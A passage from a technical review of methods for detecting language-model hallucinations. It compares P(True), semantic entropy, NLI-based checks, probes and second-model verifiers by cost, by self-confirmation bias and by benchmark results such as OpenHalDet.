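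An operator with no access to the generator's probabilities can give the question and the finished answer to an open-weight model and read that model's probabilities instead. This takes one pass and no generation. The score measures the open model's uncertainty about the answer, which may differ greatly from the generator's.

Scoring a closed generator's answers with a different, open model can help detect consistent errors. Suppose the generator always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, so its samples show no spread, while the open model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05. The surprisal of "Sydney" under the open model is 3.0 nats, high enough to flag the error. But this method can also reject a correct answer when the open model lacks a fact that the generator has. If the generator correctly answers that the protein STARD10 transports lipids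 and the open model has never learned this, the answer again has high surprisal and the verifier rejects it.

False alarms of this kind are a serious concern, since operators usually pay for a closed model because it is better than the open ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better judges and that answers from smaller models were easier to judge, so a small open model that checks a large closed one is at a disadvantage on both counts. Uncertainty also transfers poorly between models of similar size. Darshan and colleagues found that, on more than half of the questions that Dream and LLaDA both got wrong, one model repeated its error while the other's answers changed.

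Unusual phrasing raises the surprisal an open model assigns to a closed model's answer, even when the claim is correct. Asking the open model for P(True) avoids most of that problem because it then scores a verdict on the answer instead of the wording, but it still needs to have learned the fact.

### Counting calls and passes

The table below lists the extra computation each method needs for one short answer, assuming ten samples for methods that need them. "Pass" means running a model once over a text without generating anything.

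| Signal | Extra output from the generator | Work for other models |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), probability available | 1 token | none |
| P(True) from 20 sampled verdicts | 20 short replies | none |
| Stated confidence | 1 short reply | none |
| Entropy production rate | none | none |
| Another model's probabilities | none | 1 pass |
| Predictive entropy over strings | 10 answers | none |
| Semantic entropy | 10 answers | 18 to 90 NLI passes |
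| Sample-based NLI | 10 answers | 10 NLI passes |
| Evidence-based NLI | none | 1 search, then 1 NLI pass per passage |

The number of NLI passes needed for semantic entropy depends on how far the sampled answers agree. If all ten mean the same, the other nine are each compared only with the first, in both directions, which takes 18 passes. If all ten differ, there are 45 pairs and up to 90 passes. For sample-based NLI, the number of passes grows with the length of the answer, because each sentence is scored separately. The GPT-3 passages that Manakul and colleagues tested averaged eight sentences, so ten samples would require about 80 passes per passage.

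These counts leave out the input that the generator has to process again for each request. If the question comes with a 3,000-token document, ten separate requests send 30,000 tokens of input unless the provider caches the repeated part, which Anthropic's compatibility layer does not do. If the model also produces 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each answer, ten samples require 10,000 tokens of reasoning for perhaps a few hundred tokens of answers. An operator can request all ten samples at once, so the user need not wait ten times as long. P(True) can run only after the answer is complete, but a single-token verdict is quick.

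### What OpenHalDet measured

Li and colleagues timed their detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, using a single data-centre GPU. Their measure, Cost@100, is the time needed to score up to 100 answers, including any extra generation. They averaged the results over four datasets, which cover science questions, conversational questions, school mathematics and programming. The sampling methods use five samples each.

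| Method | Extra tokens per question | Cost@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0 | 4.5 s |
| Stated confidence | 3.2 | 10.9 s |
| Self-evaluation | 68.3 | 173.9 s |
| Length-normalised entropy | 224.3 | 435.3 s |
| Sample-based NLI | 224.3 | 441.1 s |
| Semantic entropy | 224.3 | 443.8 s |

Nearly all the time goes into generating samples. Comparing them by NLI adds about 6 seconds to the 435 spent on generation, and grouping them by meaning adds about 8, each less than 2% of the total. Going from five samples to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45, but grouping would still take at most about 38 seconds, compared with roughly 870 for generation. With a larger generator, comparison would take a smaller share of the time, since the NLI model stays the same size. An operator who has already generated the samples can therefore use both semantic entropy and sample-based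 NLI in little extra time.

The self-evaluation figure overstates the time needed for P(True) as defined here, because it includes 68 generated tokens per question and P(True) needs only one. P(True) should take no longer than stated confidence, which also needs one extra call and has a slightly longer reply. That puts P(True) at no more than about 11 seconds, roughly a fortieth of the time for five samples. The published time for SAR, another sampling method, is only 5.1 seconds even though SAR uses the same 224 extra tokens, so that figure probably excludes the time spent generating them.

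Absolute times depend heavily on the setup, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their times work out to about 52 tokens per second, which is slow for a model this small on such a GPU, so their program probably generated one text at a time. A server that processes many samples together would narrow the time gap considerably, but it would not change the gap in tokens, and closed providers usually charge by the token.

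*OpenHalDet* does not include evidence-based NLI. The classifier for that method is cheap to run, at about two cents per thousand claims based on MiniCheck's published cost. Searching for the evidence passages may well cost more, depending on whether the operator already has the documents. If the system retrieved the passages to write the answer, the operator has already paid for the search.

An operator choosing a detector on cost needs to know how much each additional error caught costs. Suppose a P(True) check costs a tenth as much as generating an answer, and ten samples cost ten times as much as one answer. Over 1,000 questions, the difference in cost between sampling and P(True) equals the cost of generating 9,900 answers. If sampling catches ten more errors while withholding the same number of answers, each extra error caught costs as much as 990 answers, which could be worthwhile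 in medicine but not in a trivia app. A direct test would run one-token P(True), count-based semantic entropy and evidence-based NLI on the same answers, and include searches and hidden reasoning in each method's cost. For models that return only text, sampled verdicts would have to replace P(True), and much of its cost advantage could disappear.

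## Whether a model's own signals can expose its own mistakes

P(True) and predictive entropy take little compute, but both come from the model that may have made the mistake, so they are no use if they miss the same errors it does. Researchers often call this danger self-confirmation bias, a model's tendency to judge an answer correct because it produced it or finds it plausible. The term covers two problems that need different remedies.

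A model that judges its own answers can overrate them for two reasons. It may favour an answer because the answer is its own, or training may have made the same falsehood likely both when it answers and when it judges. For example, a model trained on text that often mentions Sydney alongside Australia may name Sydney as the country's capital and then give "Sydney" a high P(True). It would score that answer just as highly if another model had written it. Hiding who wrote an answer could stop the model from favouring its own, but would not correct a falsehood learned in training.

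### An experiment that separates the two

The simplest test for favouritism has one judge score its own answers and another model's. This can mislead, because one model's mistakes may be harder to spot than the other's. Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of model B's. If B accepts 55% of A's wrong answers and 35% of its own, A's mistakes are harder to spot and neither judge favours itself. If B instead accepts 40% of A's and 60% of its own, each judge's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for its own errors, which a difference in difficulty cannot explain. A fair test matches the two sets of answers for correctness and difficulty, or has both models judge both sets.

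Shared belief could still produce the second pattern, because the training that caused A's errors also shapes its judgements. Ruling this out requires cases where both models make the same mistake. If that mistake is a short answer such as "Sydney", the text is the same whichever model wrote it, so it gets the same P(True) when the rest of the prompt is identical. Favouritism needs some cue to authorship, such as a recognisable style in a long answer or the answer's position in a conversation. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models usually have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from text that someone else supplied.

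Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was better calibrated when answers appeared in the user's message than when the same answers appeared in the model's own turn, so position in the conversation matters. Because the answers were identical, neither difficulty nor shared belief can explain the difference. However, a model may have learned to be more sceptical of user text in general, and better calibration does not necessarily mean that P(True) catches more wrong answers.

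### How far models favour their own answers

In the cross-size test by Kadavath and colleagues, smaller models' answers were easier for every model to judge, so the smallest model's own answers were the easiest for it. If favouritism were the main influence, each model should have been worst at judging its own answers. The strength of the model that wrote an answer therefore mattered more than whether that model was also the judge.

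They suggest that a model may be overconfident about its own samples, or that the samples may lie close to its decision boundary, where it is equally inclined to call an answer true or false. A model usually gives a fair probability to a wrong answer it has just sampled, but it may easily dismiss a wrong option written by someone else. Zero-shot scores cluster near 0.5, which fits the boundary explanation better, since overconfidence should push scores towards 1. However, the higher scores on arithmetic suggest some overconfidence.

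Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, attribute a model's over-trust in its answers partly to an inherent bias towards its own output. They argue that existing methods make this worse by examining only the answers the model generated. In their method, the model first justifies every candidate answer, then reads all the justifications together and gives each candidate a probability. In their illustration, a model is 70% sure that the way to mend a torn shirt is to sew the fabric together. After also justifying the option of turning the shirt inside out first, it lowers its confidence in the original answer to 30%.

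On six GPT-3.5 tests covering sentiment, entailment and common-sense questions, the new method had an average AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.642 for a version of P(True) that counted sampled verdicts. Extra text alone does not explain the gain, because the average was only 0.716 when the researchers replaced the method's justifications with ordinary reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

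The result shows that a judge does better when it considers rival answers, but it is weak evidence that models favour their own answers, because GPT-3.5 did not score another model's answers. A plausible answer shown on its own may get a high score whoever wrote it. The remedy also relies on a fixed list of options, so an open question needs some other way to find rivals. Li and colleagues suggest retrieval or a second model. If the generator proposes the rivals itself and never produces "Canberra", the judge has no correct answer to compare with "Sydney".

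The most direct comparison of how models judge their own work and that of other models comes from mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts then marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions as correct or incorrect. The three models and others also judged the steps, writing out their reasoning before giving a yes or no for each one.

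Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often than the other models' correct steps, although its rates varied less. This makes it less likely that Gemini's gap arose because GPT-5's steps were harder. Both results fit the second pattern described above. The cause could be favouritism, or each model may more easily follow proofs built the way it builds them.

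The results for wrong steps, which matter more for verification, look different. GPT-5 and Gemini each caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Favouritism would explain Gemini's result, but GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of Gemini's errors than of its own. The most likely explanation is that Gemini's errors were harder to find. Claude was the weakest of the three at mathematics, and all three judges, including Claude, caught its errors most easily.

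Many models are also lenient towards others' work. Llama 3.3 70B wrote none of the solutions, yet it accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 86% of the wrong ones. A high acceptance rate for a model's own answers therefore does not show favouritism without a comparison to how often the same model accepts others' answers.

The three models still detected some of their own errors. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, whereas accepting every step would only have matched the share of correct steps. However, the models reached these judgments by reasoning about proofs, and P(True) gives a model no room to reason about a factual answer.

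### A self-check against a separate verifier

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested self-checking with a current model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. A "prover" answers each question and supports its answer with three to five claims. A verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, which the prover must then defend or revise. The procedure treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

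Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover in each case below. In the self-check, it played both parts within a single reply.

| Verifier | Answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 itself | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 13.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 32.0 points |
| Haiku 4.5, must challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 29.1 points |

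The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, because the self-check also had to include at least one challenge. Without that requirement, Sonnet accepted every answer. Haiku is the smaller model, but its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a model is poor at challenging claims it generated itself.

The experiment does not establish this, because the two conditions differ in more than authorship. Haiku is a different model, ran in separate calls, had no access to the prover's internal reasoning, and went through more rounds on average (3.0 against 2.1). Using a second copy of Sonnet in a separate call would have isolated the effect of putting both roles in one reply. The sample is also small. If the two runs are independent, the difference of about 15 points between their gaps has a standard error of roughly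 9 points.

Given these studies, a model probably favours its own answers to some degree, particularly when it can see that they are its own. The effect appears modest, and an operator can reduce it by moving the answer to a fresh prompt. Shared belief is harder to deal with because it remains after that change.

### When the generator is confidently wrong

In the Australian example so far, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, so its samples often disagreed. Suppose that another model gives "Sydney" 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.03. Its semantic entropy is

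$$-(0.97\ln 0.97+0.03\ln 0.03)\approx 0.13\text{ nats,}$$

down from 0.61. Ten samples all name Sydney 74% of the time, and the count-based estimate is then zero. With the contradiction probabilities used earlier (0.02 for a sample that agrees and 0.95 for one that does not), the average sample-based NLI score for "Sydney" falls from 0.30 to 0.05. P(True) may also be high, though it does not have to be, because it comes from a separate query.

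A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and "Sydney" 0.03 would also have an entropy of 0.13 nats and an NLI score of 0.05 for its usual answer. The two sampling methods therefore cannot distinguish the confidently wrong model from the confidently right one. Evidence-based NLI can, because a reference sentence that names Canberra contradicts "Sydney" however confident the generator is.

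Tan and colleagues measured how much each signal loses on such errors. They built two test sets for each of four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The wrong answers were all consistent errors in one set and all changing errors in the other, with equal numbers of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. Averaging their AUROC scores over the four models and two datasets, SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA, gives:

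| Signal | Changing errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three untrained signals on changing errors and the worst on consistent ones. The second result is nearly true by definition, because the researchers chose consistent errors whose samples all agreed. Their entropy should therefore be zero, the lowest possible value. Right answers whose samples vary a little have higher entropy, which pushes AUROC below 0.5. The other signals also lose much of their power on consistent errors, which the definition does not guarantee.

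P(True) can still partly detect these errors, and does so better on TriviaQA (0.722 on average) than on SciQ (0.607). Its lowest score was 0.529, for Qwen2.5 14B on SciQ. The fourth signal is a probe, a small classifier that takes the generator's internal activations as input. It needs labelled answers and white-box access, but its results show that the activations contain more information about the error than P(True) captures. The probe still did clearly worse on consistent errors than on changing ones.

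Repeating the self-check is unlikely to recover what is missing. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge the proof steps up to 16 times with little reasoning. The majority verdict was no better than a single one, which suggests that a judge can repeat its mistakes as much as a generator does. Letting the model reason longer, however, raised the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps from 60% to 71%.

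Consistent errors also occur in stronger models than those Tan and colleagues tested. Sedoc and colleagues drew eight answers per question from Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond. The majority answer was wrong on 33 questions, and all eight samples agreed on 12 of those. The multiple-choice format makes agreement more likely, so the share of wrong answers that are unanimous could be lower for open questions.

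### Why a model repeats a falsehood

A model can make a confident error even when it has learned the right answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites work by Simhi and colleagues in which models fabricated answers despite having learned the facts. This is another reason not to treat confidence as evidence of knowledge.

One cause of a model's mistakes is an association that is usually right. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. With a chosen probability $\rho$, an attribute followed from the person's surname, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise it was random.

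The researchers then tested five detectors, including perplexity, two measures of token entropy and a trained probe. Some worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same thing happened when the researchers continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as $\rho$ rose, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not fix this.

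At $\rho=0.9$, a model with no information about a person except the surname can guess the attribute correctly at least nine times in ten. A confidence of about 0.9 is then well calibrated, but it is the same for right and wrong guesses. Telling them apart requires information about the particular person, which better calibration cannot provide.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody knows $\rho$ for real training data, so they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and divided the results into five groups by this overlap. The models' stated confidence (on a scale from 1 to 5) and the share of samples that gave the most common answer both rose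 with the overlap. On the two smaller models, where they could run the other detectors, most of those detectors were barely better than guessing in the group with the greatest overlap.

"Sydney" would probably belong in that group, since many articles mention both Sydney and Australia. But Wikipedia overlap is only a stand-in for what a model has learned, and the groups may differ in other ways that affect detection. The study did not test P(True) or semantic entropy by name. Its results on agreement between samples are directly relevant to semantic entropy, while its closest evidence on P(True) is the rise in stated confidence.

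In long answers, a model's earlier text can also make a falsehood more likely. If a biography begins by naming the wrong university, the model may then invent a matching campus and professors. Chakrabarti studied this in Qwen3 models by checking the claims in long responses against the web. An unsupported claim made the next one more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

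The study then compared semantic entropy on the first unsupported claim in a run with its value on the unsupported claims that followed directly:

| Model | First claim | Later claims | Number of later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the 10,900 later claims than on the 2,858 first claims. Chakrabarti's conclusion that semantic entropy cannot detect the later errors overstates this result. Lower entropy makes an error harder to flag, but detection depends on how far the error's entropy exceeds that of supported claims, which the comparison leaves out. The drop could therefore weaken detection a great deal or very little.

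The title's claim that larger models are less reliable refers to how steeply errors increase within a response relative to their initial level. On LongFact++, one of the benchmarks, the overall share of supported claims still rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest.

### What is independent of the generator

Independence can mean that a different model makes the judgment or that the facts come from somewhere else. The signals differ on both:

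| Signal | What makes the judgment | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | the generator | the generator's training |
| Semantic entropy | an NLI model, which only groups the answers | the generator's samples |
| Sample-based NLI | an NLI model | the generator's samples |
| P(True) from a second model | the second model | the second model's training |
| Evidence-based NLI | an NLI model | documents |

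A model's bias toward its own answers can affect only P(True) from the generator, because this is the only method in which the same model writes and judges the answer. A false belief that the model holds consistently can cause predictive entropy, P(True) from the generator and sample-based NLI to miss the error. Sample-based NLI uses a separate classifier, but it checks the answer against other samples from the same model, which may repeat the mistake.

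Evidence-based NLI is independent in both respects only if the retrieved documents are. If the generator writes the search query and includes its own answer ("Sydney Australian capital history"), the search may return pages that favour that answer. A retrieved page may also repeat a misconception the generator learned in training, or a language model may have written it.

### A second language model as the check

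When there is no suitable document to check an answer against, the obvious alternative is a second language model. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first examined how much more information they could extract from the generator's own samples. They noted that semantic entropy and several related methods all start from the same table of how strongly each sampled answer entails each of the others, and differ only in how they turn that table into a score.

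The researchers therefore trained a graph neural network on labelled examples to find the best formula they could, and treated its performance on new questions as an approximate ceiling. They did this for Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on TriviaQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The best existing method came close to the ceiling in every case, though the best method varied, so better formulas for the same samples are unlikely to help much. The true ceiling could be higher than the network reached, and the estimate does not apply to P(True) or token probabilities, which are not in the table.

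To add new information, Xue and colleagues sampled answers from a second model and built another table, which compares the generator's answers with the second model's. One simple score is the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average entailment in a table. They combined the two distances, $D_{\text{self}}$ and $D_{\text{cross}}$, as a weighted average:

$$D=(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{cross}}$$

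If the NLI model makes no mistakes, two samples from the model that answers "Sydney" with probability 0.97 agree with probability 0.97² + 0.03², or 0.94, so $D_{\text{self}}$ is 0.06. If the second model gives "Canberra" 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05, samples from the two models agree only about 8% of the time, so $D_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.92, and with equal weights the combined score is 0.49. A generator that gave "Canberra" 0.97 would have the same $D_{\text{self}}$ but a combined score of 0.09, so the second model is needed to tell the two cases apart.

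A second model fails to catch the error if it has learned the same falsehood. If it assigned 0.90 to "Sydney" and 0.05 to "Canberra", it would agree with the generator's wrong answer, and the combined score would again be 0.09, the same as for a correct answer. As with borrowed probabilities, a high score may also mean that the second model is wrong rather than the generator.

In the experiments, the extra table clearly raised the approximate ceiling, and the weighted average came very close to the new ceiling. A weaker second model helped even when the generator was Llama 3 70B. The researchers tested 20 pairings of generator and verifier, and also describe a staged version that calls the second model for only some questions.

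Tan and colleagues found a similar gain for consistent errors. They passed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the probe's score with the score from the generator's own probe. Average AUROC on consistent errors rose from 0.807 to 0.864. When they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, it rose from 0.749 to 0.828.

They also compared second models of different sizes on the consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ:

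| Second model | Generator's probe alone | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Here the generator had little advantage in detecting its own errors. An outside model less than half its size detected them almost as well as the generator's own signals did, and the large models did better. In a different test, Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for self-knowledge. They trained two models of similar ability but with different pretraining data to predict which questions a model could answer. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. A second model may therefore provide slightly less information about what the generator knows but more about the facts.

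### How often two models make the same mistake

The value of a second model depends on how often it makes the same errors as the generator. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a consistent error. On the rest, Llama answered correctly, made a different mistake or varied between samples, and any of these would produce some disagreement.

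That figure is encouraging, but it describes only one pair of models, and the second had five times as many parameters and presumably knew more of the answers. An operator who checks the strongest closed model with an open one is using a weaker model to check a stronger one, and the proportion of shared errors could be quite different. The causes of consistent errors also suggest that models from different developers share some of them, since they train on much of the same public text. Wang and colleagues saw confidence rise with Wikipedia overlap in all four of their models, which came from three developers, but they did not measure whether the models gave the same wrong answers.

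Sedoc and colleagues provide a partial check with newer models. Sonnet's eight samples agreed on 142 GPQA Diamond questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 12 of them. With Haiku as a strict verifier, the procedure withheld the "reliable" mark from 8 of the 12 wrong answers (two-thirds) and 27 of the 130 correct ones (about a fifth).

The second model also needs enough knowledge of the subject to judge the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, Sonnet's answers that Haiku accepted were right 15.2% of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than those it did not accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not assess. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time, 27.9 percentage points more often than the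 rest. But in engineering, which had only 25 questions, the answers this verifier accepted were right less often than the rest. An operator would need labelled questions from each subject to find out where a second model's approval makes an answer more likely to be right.

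## Direct comparisons of the three signals

The studies so far show which errors each signal can miss, but not how much those errors matter on an ordinary mix of answers. Measuring that requires running the signals on the same answers, and researchers who have done so rank them differently. In comparisons from 2023 and 2024, semantic entropy clearly outperformed P(True). In a much broader comparison from 2026, P(True) was ahead, and semantic entropy had the lowest average of the nine methods that need only text or token probabilities.

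### The early lead of semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons on OPT base models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, with about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The largest model answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. Its AUROC scores were:

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.767 |
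| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Number of distinct meanings in ten samples | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The method in the last row counts distinct meanings without using probabilities, yet on TriviaQA it scores within about 0.04 of the full method. It falls much further behind on CoQA, where the answers to most questions had only one or two meanings.

Kuhn and colleagues reported P(True) only as a curve, which lay so far below the others that they left it out of their opening figure to avoid stretching the scale. Their prompt included ten worked examples and the model's own sampled answers, close to the version that worked best for Kadavath and colleagues, so the poor result was probably due to the model judging the answers. Kadavath and colleagues used a proprietary 52-billion-parameter model and found that self-evaluation improved with size, while the largest open model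 that Kuhn and colleagues used had 30 billion parameters.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 on chat models, using trivia, biomedical, search-engine and reading questions and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy again scored higher than entropy over strings (0.790 against 0.691) and P(True), whose prompt again included worked examples. By the end of 2024, the published evidence favoured semantic entropy.

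### OpenHalDet, where the order changes

The *OpenHalDet* benchmark of Li and colleagues covers 17 datasets and four main models, and every detector scores the same answers. Methods that need samples share five per question, drawn at a temperature of 1.0. The benchmark calls P(True) "self-evaluation". The model takes the role of a strict teacher, gets no worked examples and ends its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The program uses the probability of that verdict if it is available and the word itself otherwise.

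The benchmark's entropy over strings is labelled "LN-Entropy", for length-normalised, but the published formula averages the log-probabilities of whole answers without dividing by length, so it is listed here as plain predictive entropy. The AUROC scores below are averages over the eight question-answering datasets.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
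| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Sample-based NLI | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

P(True) performs best by a wide margin on the two Qwen models. On the two Llama models, sample-based NLI scores one or two points higher than P(True), and perplexity beats both. Perplexity is also simpler than the other two methods, because it is computed from the probabilities of the answer itself and needs no second call, samples or classifier.

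P(True)'s lead over the entropy measures also depends on the questions. On TriviaQA, averaged over the four models, sample-based NLI scores 0.86, P(True) 0.82, predictive entropy 0.77 and semantic entropy 0.73. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the scores are 0.67, 0.59, 0.58 and 0.57, in the same order. Repeated errors should be frequent on such questions, and every signal that relies on the generator is much weaker on them.

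Li and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on seven of the datasets. P(True) averaged 0.740, perplexity 0.718, predictive entropy 0.646, sample-based NLI 0.645 and semantic entropy 0.620. On the same datasets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.722 with P(True) and 0.702 with sample-based NLI. The larger model was thus slightly better at judging its own answers, but comparing its samples was less informative, and both entropy measures also scored slightly lower. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that consistent errors make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models, although two models from different releases cannot establish a trend.

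Some detectors trained on labelled answers using the model's hidden states do better than any of these signals. SAPLMA, a small neural network of this kind, averages 0.780 on question answering over the four main models, against 0.727 for P(True). However, another trained network, ICR Probe, averages only 0.599. On Qwen3 14B, SAPLMA and P(True) both score 0.74, although P(True) needs no labels.

The benchmark also includes semantic entropy probes, a 2024 method by Kossen and colleagues that predicts semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. Li and colleagues say they trained their version on whether answers were right or wrong instead of on semantic entropy, so its scores do not test the original method.

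### Beyond question answering

The order changes again on other kinds of task. The figures below average the published AUROC scores over the four main models.

| Task | P(True) | Sample-based NLI | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.727 | 0.672 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.703 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.607 | 0.674 | 0.666 | 0.577 | 0.689 |
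| Summaries | 0.612 | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.531 | 0.579 |
| School mathematics | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.556 | 0.714 |
| Theorem-based science | 0.665 | 0.530 | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.590 |
| Programming | 0.680 | 0.584 | 0.637 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
| Tool calls | 0.685 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.601 | 0.769 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.551 | 0.685 | 0.662 | 0.621 | 0.705 |

P(True) is strongest on school mathematics and programming. A model can check a calculation or a line of code by reading it, without comparing samples. Sample-based NLI performs close to chance on theorem-based science and poorly on programming, probably because its classifier learned from ordinary English sentences rather than formulas or code.

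P(True) does worst on multilingual reading, scoring 0.505 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.522 with Llama 3.2 3B. This is unlikely to be a general effect of language, since Yeom and colleagues measured an average of 0.691 on translated multiple-choice questions in six languages. The cause may be how this prompt handles a long passage followed by a one-letter answer.

With retrieved text, P(True) reaches 0.730 on Llama 3.1 8B but no more than 0.592 on the other three models. The only NLI verifier Li and colleagues tested is sample-based. It compares each answer with five others from the same model and ignores any supplied passage. They did not test evidence-based NLI, which compares the answer with the passage directly and is the method best suited to this task. They could have tested it on seven of their 17 datasets, which supply a passage that should settle the answer.

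Averaged over all 17 datasets and the four models, P(True) scores 0.698, perplexity 0.682, predictive entropy 0.665, sample-based NLI 0.655 and semantic entropy 0.599. The gap between P(True) and perplexity is small enough that a different choice of datasets could reverse it.

### How firm the benchmark's scores are

Some of the scores are based on very few answers. P(True) has an AUROC of 0.969 for Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, far above its score on any other question-answering dataset. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that a signal ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. All 17 scores in that column are multiples of 1/128, which is what 64 pairs would produce. That many pairs can come from as few as 16 answers and at most 65. Without HotpotQA, the average for P(True) on this model falls from 0.769 to 0.740. P(True) still leads the other signals comfortably,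 but the HotpotQA score accounts for part of its margin.

The programming results have a similar weakness. HumanEval contains 164 problems, and Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, so the test set has about 33 answers. At that size, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10, so most differences between detectors on HumanEval could be due to chance.

The predictive entropy scores for Qwen3 8B also need caution because they match the perplexity scores to the last digit on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the sample probabilities are missing, the program instead uses the average surprisal of the single answer, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. This probably happened here, and if so, those 13 scores don't measure the spread of samples.

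None of the published AUROC scores is below 0.5, although dozens lie between 0.50 and 0.53. A detector with no useful signal should score below 0.5 about half the time, so the program probably reports whichever direction of the score works better. That would raise weak scores slightly and could make a detector that ranks answers backwards look useful. An operator without labelled answers can't tell which direction works better. This hardly affects the strongest results, but many of the detectors that score near 0.55 may be no better than guessing.

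### P(True) against the likelihood of the answer

Perplexity did surprisingly well in *OpenHalDet*, so it is unclear whether P(True) improves detection enough to justify a second model call. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tests this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, with five open-weight models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters.

In this study, the program scores given answer options instead of having the models write answers. An option's score is either the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities or that sum divided by the number of tokens. The program picks the option with the highest score, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and uses the chosen option's probability as the confidence.

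P(True) then comes from a prompt without worked examples that asks the same model about the option chosen by the averaged rule. The AUROC scores were:

| Model | Benchmark | Averaged likelihood | P(True) | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
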